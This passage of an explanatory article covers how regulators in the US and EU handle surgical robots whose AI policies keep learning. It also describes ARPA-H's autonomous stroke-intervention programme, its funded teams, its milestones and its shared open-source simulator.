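Regulators authorise the version of a device that its manufacturer submits. A policy that keeps learning from operations would soon differ from the version they reviewed. In *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, a 2026 summary from the publisher Frontiers, a team from King's College London calls for changes to licensing, device classification and monitoring after approval to deal with this. The team wants surgeons to remain the chief decision-makers.

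In the United States, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which specifies in advance how a model may change after clearance. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls these plans the decisive instrument for adaptive medical systems. For example, a plan for a surgical robot might allow the manufacturer to retrain the policy on new recordings if the new version passes a fixed set of tests.

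The tests would have to be demanding because a clean record applies to only one version of a policy. If 1,301 operations show that version 1 is safe enough, they provide little evidence about version 2, which may make different mistakes. A manufacturer that updates the policy every month would never collect enough operations on any version. It could update only the policy and leave the safety filter around it unchanged, but this would protect patients only from the harms that the filter's limits cover.

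In the European Union, a surgical robot has to meet the rules for medical devices, and the AI Act adds obligations for high-risk systems. AI for surgical navigation and robotic control is expected to count as high-risk, according to *Endoscopic Depth Estimation Based on Deep Learning*. The additional obligations don't apply yet, because the EU has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* notes that it is still unclear who is accountable when an AI system acts without a human involved.

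ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, describes how manufacturers should identify hazards, reduce risks and watch for new ones after sale. It doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers can't use it to work out how many clean trials a robot needs. Participants at the US workshop named standardised evaluation among the field's urgent needs.

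### A programme with two deadlines

The largest test of these ideas will probably come from the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme at ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds high-risk health research. The programme will spend up to $175.3 million over five years. Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) reported the awards to seven teams in August 2026.

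The main target is stroke. In a thrombectomy, a specialist threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to the brain and removes a clot. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* page, only 12% of the 335,000 eligible US patients receive the procedure each year, and more than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that offers it. For many of these patients, the alternative to a robot is no thrombectomy. An injury rate that would be unacceptable in gallbladder surgery, where a surgeon is usually available, might therefore be acceptable for thrombectomy.

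Four teams are building robots that steer through blood vessels. Siemens Healthineers plans to combine a physical model with reinforcement learning, and Philips plans to use imitation learning with a steerable catheter. Magnendo, a robotics company, will guide a wire with a magnet, and the University of California, San Diego, is developing a soft robot that grows along the vessel. Two other teams are working on tiny robots that move inside the body.

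Funding depends on research milestones. The teams have to demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a bench or biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. Neither milestone requires a trial in a living patient, so a team that meets both will still have to show that its robot is safe in people.

The seventh team, led by the software company Kitware, is building a shared simulator for testing the four vessel robots. Kitware's contract is worth up to $17.5 million (Kitware, 2026), about a tenth of the programme's maximum budget. The simulator will be open source and include a range of patient anatomies. According to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, which leads the simulation development, the work also supports the FDA's evaluation of the robots.

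A common test makes the robots easier to compare, but any flaw in it affects all of them. If the simulated vessel walls are too strong, for example, all four robots could pass while pushing too hard. Apadula reports in *ARPA-H Launches the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) Program* that the programme also pays the FDA's device centre to help define the evaluation metrics and a physical testbed. This is a partial safeguard against such flaws. The robots must also estimate their own uncertainty and detect when a catheter or wire buckles, which can be a sign that it is pressing against a vessel wall.
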